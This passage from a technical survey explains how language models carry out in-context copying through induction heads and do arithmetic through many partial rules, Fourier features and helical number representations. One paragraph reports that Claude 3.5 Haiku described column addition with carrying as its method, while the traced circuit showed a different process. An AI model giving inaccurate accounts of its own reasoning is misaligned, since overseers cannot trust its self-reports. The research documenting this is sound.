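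The changes in individual predictions also fit the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. The models got better at predicting repeated phrases, and worse where a repeated word had a new continuation. For example, they got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

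Two things happening at once may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Normally the key at position j comes from that position alone. They mixed in the key from the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This provides the previous token without a separate head, so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

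Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for the large models, partly because the cost rises faster than model size. They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
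| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also describe individual heads in their largest model. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word when a sentence was repeated in another language. Another was tested on made-up lines such as "April fish", each labeled with a number for its category. At the end of a line like "January bird", about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines that also paired a month with an animal, rather than to lines like "grey bird", which shares a word but not the pattern. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match tokens by meaning as well as identity, but they couldn't trace the mechanism in a model of that size.

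### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on how much text a model processes at each training update. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, induction heads appear after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages reduces the updates needed by about 23% but raises the total number of tokens by about 55%. The predictions correlated with the observed timing at 0.986, for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size itself made no significant difference.

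Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Ordinary writing often repeats pairs of tokens, such as a first name and surname, which makes copying useful. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of training passages with repeated pairs, the heads became weaker, and when the share was 30% they didn't form. They also didn't form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer. Training on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee an induction head, but under normal conditions one forms early in training.

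### Counting with partial matches

The textbook rule doesn't specify what to predict when the same word has had several continuations. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) derived an answer for small transformers trained on random sequences in which each token depends on the previous k tokens. Each sequence has its own probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context.

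A two-layer induction circuit can provably compare the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens and use each stretch as evidence for the token that followed it. In the simplest case, where all k positions count equally, a stretch that matches in n positions has weight e^(βn), where β depends on the size of the attention weights.

Suppose k is 2, β is 2 and the text ends in "the red". Earlier in the text, "fox" followed "the red" once, and "hat" followed "red" three times when a different word came before "red". The full match gives "fox" a vote of e^4, or 54.6. The three partial matches give "hat" a vote of 3 × e^2, or 22.2. If we ignore the rest of the text, the circuit predicts "fox" with a probability of 71% and "hat" with 29%. With a larger β, the result is closer to counting only full matches.

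Some models place a special token at the start of every text. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that attention to this token can work like a small extra count for every word in the vocabulary, so words that haven't yet appeared still get some probability. Older n-gram language models used similar corrections, called smoothing. Trained transformers, including standard ones, showed the predicted patterns. The partial matching may also explain why Redwood's account improved when it used the last three tokens, although Redwood's model learned from English text.

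This finding gives some support to Kambhampati's description of language models as "n-gram models on steroids". But an induction head takes its counts from the current input, not the training text, so it can predict a sequence whose statistics did not appear in the training text.

### Removing the heads from larger models

Researchers have since run the missing ablations on larger models. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights on random tokens arranged in a pattern that simple induction can't handle.

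They made chunks by arranging the same few tokens in different orders, then repeated the chunks in a random sequence. If the chunks are a b c, b c a and c b a, then "c" is followed by "a" in the second chunk but by "b" in the third, so the right token after "c" depends on which chunk it belongs to. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger repeating groups.

All three models learned to predict these sequences from context. When Saanum and colleagues ablated every induction head, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend to continuations from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended equally to all continuations.

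The later heads rely on other heads that bring forward information about preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, one of these attends one position back, like the first head in the textbook circuit. After Saanum and colleagues removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it lost almost all of its preference for the right chunk. Under the textbook account, it should have stopped finding those tokens too. The larger circuit evidently has other ways to find them and uses the removed head mainly for the wider context.

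The same sensitivity to context appears in English. One passage mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, then says the writer likes the city with the Alamo and stops at "San". At that point, one of the later induction heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. Here the model may also be using what it learned about the Alamo in training, so the random tokens are cleaner evidence of a general rule.

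Other models also depend on these heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on recalling items from a list. After recalling one item, the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model recalled the next in order with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 of its induction heads lowered this probability to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads. Removing a single head made little difference, so many heads seem to share the work. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between induction heads and random heads in a model that processes spoken language.

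### Learning from examples

"In-context learning" also has a narrower meaning, few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", and then a new case, "wet:". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that few-shot learning depends mostly on a different set of heads.

Function vector heads are attention heads whose outputs represent the task. To find them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. As the model processes this shuffled prompt, they insert the recorded output. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

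Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven models, the top 2% of heads of each kind didn't overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so earlier ablations of induction heads had also removed some heads that carried task information.

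When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

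This makes sense because the answer in the example with opposites, "dry", isn't in the prompt, so induction heads have nothing to copy. A function vector can indicate that the task is to give opposites, but the model still has to get "dry" from its weights.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, but they saw no changes in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions and only look less like induction heads as they gain more functions. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot learning.

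*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on a standard model, models that gained layers during training, and models that run the same layers several times. In all of them, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, losing induction heads also hurt few-shot learning, especially in the two newer designs. Induction heads therefore seem to matter for few-shot learning in some models, but the evidence no longer suggests that they are its main mechanism. This weakens Olsson and colleagues' broader proposal, but not the evidence for the copying mechanism.

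### Which claim about retrieval this refutes

An induction head finds an item in a text and copies it, much like the search function in a word processor. So a sceptic could accept everything above and say it confirms that language models look answers up.

Induction heads refute the strongest form of the claim that models only retrieve, which is that every answer comes from matching the input to something stored in the weights during training. There are far too many random sequences for the weights to store the continuation of each one. The model instead uses an intermediate quantity, the mark that identifies the previous token, and the same steps work for any tokens. By the definition used here, finding the right place to copy from is a computation, even though the last step is retrieval from context.

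This also counts against the idea that a model only recombines fragments of its training text, because the order of the tokens in a random sequence comes entirely from the prompt. The evidence is most complete for small attention-only models, where researchers have read the mechanism from the weights. For the Qwen and Llama models, researchers know that the behaviour depends on these heads, but they haven't traced every step.

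Induction heads don't refute the weaker claim that a model's answers always come from either its weights or its context. An induction head only produces tokens that are already in the text. The translation head found by Olsson and colleagues seems to go further, since the translated word may be new to the text, but the model presumably learned the link between the two words in training. The rotation algorithm computes sums that are in neither the prompt nor the weights, but Nanda and colleagues found it in networks trained only on modular addition. To refute the weaker claim for language models, researchers need to find a model trained on ordinary text that also computes answers found in neither place.

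## Arithmetic by many partial rules in large models

Large language models learn some arithmetic from ordinary text. A model that can work out 226 − 68 in one forward pass produces an answer that isn't in the prompt and may not be in its weights either, which induction heads can't do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found thousands of neurons that each follow a rough rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and that together usually pick out the right number. They concluded that models neither use a general algorithm, such as column addition, nor recall the answers from training.

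### Locating the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt contained two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. The researchers used only prompts whose result is a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Pythia-6.9B, an older model, got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

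The researchers used activation patching to find the parts that matter. For example, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output on "21 + 17 =". Let r be the right answer, 158, and r′ the other prompt's answer, 38. If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the probability afterwards, the component's effect is

½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)].

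The effect is large if the replacement makes 38 more probable or 158 less probable.

Few attention heads had a large effect. In Llama3-8B, six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operations, each copying one part of the problem (the first number, the operation or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers do the rest of the computation there. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from about halfway through the model's 32 layers.

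To test this circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and compared the right answer's logit with the highest logit. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96. That score doesn't mean 96% accuracy, because the circuit can still score nearly 1 when the right answer's logit is a close second.

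In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score, for a total of 3,200 per operation. The sets for different operations overlap only partly.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues mapped each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and sorted the patterns into five types:

- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
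- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder. One neuron responds when the result is divisible by 8, and the tokens it promotes include 192, 384 and 288.
- **Digit pattern:** certain digits are in certain places. One neuron responds to results with a 6 in the tens place and promotes 164, 163 and 464.
- **Identical numbers:** the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such neurons promote 0.
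- **Several results:** in division only, the neuron promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

The list has no separate type for exact values, although a digit pattern that fixes all three digits amounts to one.

The researchers labeled a neuron with a rule if the rule covered more than 60% of the k prompts the neuron responded to most strongly, where k is the total number of prompts the rule covers. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation had at least one. The 60% threshold is low for broad rules. Half of all sums are even, so a neuron with random activity would reach about 50% for "the result is even". A narrow rule is much less likely to match by chance.

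Some neurons directly raise the logits of suitable answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and mostly supply information to later neurons.

### One subtraction, rule by rule

For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180. The table combines that rule with three made-up rules of the same types. Each rule gives one point to every candidate answer that fits it.

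| Candidate answer | 148 | 152 | 155 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. If each rule adds 2 to the logit of every number it fits, 158 is e^2, or about 7.4, times as probable as 152 or 155. 158 would still be the most probable without the remainder rule, but it would tie with 152 and 155 without the last-digit rule.

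Experiments on Llama3-8B fit this account. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons labeled with it, then tested 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. On the covered prompts, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. For most rules, it fell less on the other prompts. The researchers say accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still support the right answer and many neurons don't respond to all the prompts their rules cover.

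For each prompt, the researchers also switched off the neurons whose rules fit that sum. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could also trace how the rules developed. The rules appeared gradually, and the model already depended on them at the earliest stage examined. The researchers found no sign of the switch from stored to computed answers that Nanda and colleagues saw in their modular addition network. However, the analysis began only once Pythia was fairly good at arithmetic, so it would have missed any earlier phase of memorizing.

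### Separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

The rules may be more organised than a list of types suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models handle the units, tens and hundreds with largely separate groups of neurons. ("Modular" here refers to separate modules, not to clock-style arithmetic.)

The researchers studied addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which treat a number like 347 as one token. None of the sums in the main experiments involved carrying. For each neuron, they measured how well its activity distinguished between digit sums in one place, such as 7 + 1 and 3 + 5 in the units. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the group for that place.

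They then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. The correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578, and the correct answer to 261 + 512 is 773. When they copied only the units group's activity from the second sum into the first, the model answered 573, which has the first answer's hundreds and tens and the second answer's units. Neither sum has this answer, so looking up whole sums would not explain it.

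The table shows how often such a copy changed the model's output to exactly the predicted number:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
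| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

In the largest model, most copies failed to produce the predicted number. The figures also use whichever threshold worked best for each group, so they may overstate the results. But the effects were specific. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the predicted sum rose from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no other mixture of the two answers' digits gained more than about 5 percentage points.

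The groups don't seem to handle carrying. The researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into 347 + 231. If the group also supplied the carried 1, the model should have answered 582. The answer that gained most was 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. Some other part of the model presumably works out the carry.

Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it only has to produce the first digit of the answer in the first forward pass. In that pass, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that soon faded, and none for the units. They suggest that the model checks the tens in case they carry into the hundreds. Digit groups appear with both ways of splitting numbers, but a model that writes one digit at a time doesn't need all three groups at once.

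Baeumel and colleagues' groups together included about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that were enough in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments. Many neurons in the larger groups may contribute little, because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons that respond to digits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons that affect the answer.

A small, exploratory comparison suggests that the two accounts describe the same neurons. One neuron in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999. An apparent rule about a range may be part of calculating the hundreds digit.

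### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Storing "226 − 68 =" as a piece of text would not help a model solve a word problem about someone who has 226 apples and gives away 68. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, use the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format, then looked for those that ranked high in all three.

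The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. The shared neurons preserved most of the right answer's logit when the researchers averaged out all other neurons in the later layers. When they averaged out only the shared neurons, performance dropped quickly, while averaging out the same number of random neurons did little harm. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they don't show whether the model reads the problem the same way in each format.

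The format can greatly affect accuracy. On the same multiplications, the 8-billion-weight model got 96.9% right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues took problems the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures, while copying activity from random neurons corrected almost none.

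Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The test is good evidence that the neurons have the same effect on the output in every format. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures, because the copied activity already carries information about the right answer. Copying it would help even if the model made the original mistake much earlier, while reading the problem.

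The researchers also labelled the shared neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' method. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the sets overlapped far more than chance would predict. The researchers added labels for exact values, but these were rare. In the symbolic format, the 8-billion-weight model's addition neurons received 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for remainders of the result and 22 for exact results. A neuron for one exact result responds to many pairs of numbers with that result, so even it isn't an entry in a table of sums.

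### How an attribution graph traces an answer

Because one neuron can serve many features, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a network to replace the model's MLP layers. Its features are artificial neurons that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "a number ending in 6". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained the replacement to match the real MLP outputs while using few features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the replacement had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

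For a given prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights from the real model and add correction terms wherever the replacement's outputs differ from the real ones. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

An attribution graph maps the effects that lead from the tokens in the prompt, through the model's features, to the logits. The effects flowing into a feature add up to its total input. The researchers remove the connections that matter least and group similar features by hand. They use the graph to hypothesize a mechanism, then test it by changing the features' contributions in the real model.

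### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its graph of the computation has two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Among the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes it.

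Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path "lookup-table features." The one for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that children learn by heart.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this middle step. A feature becomes active only if its total input is high enough. Suppose a feature received one contribution from each number and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so the feature's combined input over those two sums would be just as high. It would have to be active for at least one of them, though neither equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore has to combine features for particular pairs instead of taking its input directly from the two numbers.

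The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of some features' activity. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" changed the answer to 91, not 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the features for the rough sizes of 36 and 59 suppressed the size path but not the last-digit path.

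### The same features outside arithmetic

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, where each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active when the model has to predict that a period that began at minute 6 ends at minute 45.

In another example, the model has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The training data may well have included references to this volume, but if the model had recalled the year, the replacement should not have changed the last digit to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. How the model selects addition and the numbers to add remains unexplained.

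The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. They also activate other features that, given the remaining multiplication, lead to 27.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation showed the same two paths as before, so the model's description is poor evidence of its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

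### How much the graphs miss

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which can reach the same result as the original model in a different way. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement model's average error in reproducing the MLP outputs, adjusted for output size, was 21.7%. Correction terms make up the difference for a given prompt but don't explain it. A carrying step could therefore exist in the original model without appearing in the graph.

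The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to a particular token. On a sentence that needs an induction head, the graph shows that an earlier "Sally" makes "Sally" more likely now, but not why the head attended to the earlier one. This matters less for short sums, where attention mostly moves the numbers and the MLP layers combine them.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing a feature in the graph's version of the model and in the real model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. They also mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 at first, as one for sums ending in 5, because the texts that activated it tended to continue with a number ending in 5. They could correct the label by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few other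 tasks allow.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as a biased sample and present them as existence proofs. For addition, the main support comes from experiments on the real model and from Nikankin and colleagues, who found similar rules in other models by studying individual neurons.

### Does a set of partial rules count as computing?

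Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as a combination of many memorized rules rather than a real algorithm. Column addition repeats one short procedure for numbers of any length, but a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results between 1,150 and 1,180. On this view, a model that seems to add has memorized enough regularities to cover the sums it is usually given, which is closer to memorizing answers than to using a general method of addition.

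The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one estimating the size of the sum and the other finding its last digit, would be hard to extend to long numbers. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the size estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. That is easy enough for two-digit numbers, but adding two ten-digit numbers would require the same precision on a total of up to 20 billion. A model could instead split long numbers into pieces over several forward passes, but it would then have to carry correctly between the pieces.

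*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes such a failure in a version of Llama with about 1 billion weights that had extra training on arithmetic. A linear probe could read the last digits of the two numbers from the model's internal values, but could barely detect the last digit of their sum. Even when the internal representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. The paper concludes that training can produce orderly representations of numbers without producing a procedure that works on longer ones.

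The opposing view is that rules are a computation if they combine to produce answers that were not stored, even if each rule is a small lookup. Pencil-and-paper addition works this way. The rough size and last digit of a result are intermediate quantities, and changing them changes the answer in mostly predictable ways. There are 90,601 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, but Nikankin and colleagues needed only 3,200 neurons in the later layers to account for most of the model's performance. If each neuron stored one sum, they would cover less than 4% of these additions. Neurons could store sums in more compressed ways, but most of these neurons respond to properties that many sums share.

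A procedure also doesn't have to work for numbers of any size to count as computation. The rotation network can't represent a number above 112, yet it computes sums within its range. By the definition used so far, the evidence favours computation for short sums in Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it doesn't show that these models have a general method for addition.

A model's errors could provide further evidence of how it adds. If it looks up whole sums, it should do much worse on sums that rarely appear in its training text than on common ones of similar size. If it combines partial rules, a wrong answer should often be partly right, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95, which have the correct last digit but the wrong size. If it adds in columns, errors should become more common as the number of carries grows, and longer numbers should need more steps but no new rules.

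Researchers have only a little of this evidence so far. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more rules on average, but the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This suggests that errors come from weak rules rather than missing ones, although the difference in support was small. A stronger test would use a model whose training text is public, so that researchers could check which sums it had seen and whether its rules also work on sums it had not.

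## Numbers on a helix: does a large model add as the small ones do?

Wrong answers from larger models tend to be partly right. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, commercial models from 2022 and 2023, on addition problems. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, which leaves the last digit correct, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. A model that recalled whole sums would be unlikely to make such errors, although dropping a carry in column addition can also make an answer 10 too low.

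Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models represent numbers with Fourier features, like the small networks that do modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) go further in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, arguing that three mid-sized models add with a version of the Clock, the algorithm that adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. If they are right, models trained on ordinary text use a version of the procedure that researchers found in one-layer networks.

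### Long and short waves in GPT-2

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, in sentences such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then got 99.74% of unseen problems right. When they converted the output of individual layers directly into logits, the logits rose and fell in regular waves across the possible answers. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher logits to all even numbers, while other layers gave higher logits to numbers near 108, the right answer. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

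The researchers then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Filtered layers | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLP layers left the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from the attention layers left them off by less than 6. The long waves therefore set the rough size of the answer, and the short waves set its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues later traced two similar paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

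The short waves come from training on text. Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on addition alone, starting from random weights, and it didn't develop them. It got 94.44% of the test sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smallest GPT-2, trained the same way, got only 53.95% right. When they gave this model the number embeddings of a model trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Periodic features evidently make addition easier to learn, but a network can add fairly well without them.

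### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that had no extra training on arithmetic. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J's vectors for numbers, they found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found a direction along which the vectors move steadily as the number grows. A point that circles while it moves along a straight line traces a helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore model the vector for a number a as

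h(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine quantities:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C, fitted to the model, maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. The four circles share one line, so the shape is a generalised helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period of 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361, so they relied on later experiments to justify including it.

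Take 36 + 59. On each circle, a number's angle is 360 degrees times the number divided by the period, minus any whole turns:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

In every row, the first two entries add up to the third after subtracting any full turns. On the circle of period 10, for example, 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5.

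The model can't get this result by adding the two vectors. On that circle, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). Their sum, (0, −1.18), points to 270 degrees, halfway between the positions for 7 and 8. To add the angles, the model needs products of the coordinates, as in the cosine identity: (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1, the cosine of 180 degrees.

The helix also suggests why errors of 10 are so common. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Suppose GPT-J scores candidates as the Clock does, with all four circles counting equally. Then the correct answer, 95, scores 4.00, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the circle of period 100.

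Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether dropped carries could explain the low answers. If so, these answers should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but there was no significant difference. They concluded that the errors probably arise when the model converts the sum's helix into an answer.

A line alone would be simpler than a helix, but it would have to be extremely precise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors and used positions along it to add numbers. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

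### Patching in a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show that it does. For example, they could run GPT-J on 12 + 59, replace the vector for 12 with the fitted helix's vector for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. If the model uses only what the helix captures, the logit should rise as much as it does with the real vector for 36.

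They compared the helix with two fits of the same size. One was a polynomial, built from powers of a up to the ninth. The other came from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, whatever they represent. The table shows the average rise in the right answer's logit at the layer where each method worked best:

| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
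|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector. The circles alone had 82%, so they carry most of the information. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, but not when the researchers fitted it to the numbers in a random order. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. PCA did better than the helix on three of the other tasks. One of them, solving x − a = 0, only requires the model to repeat a, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

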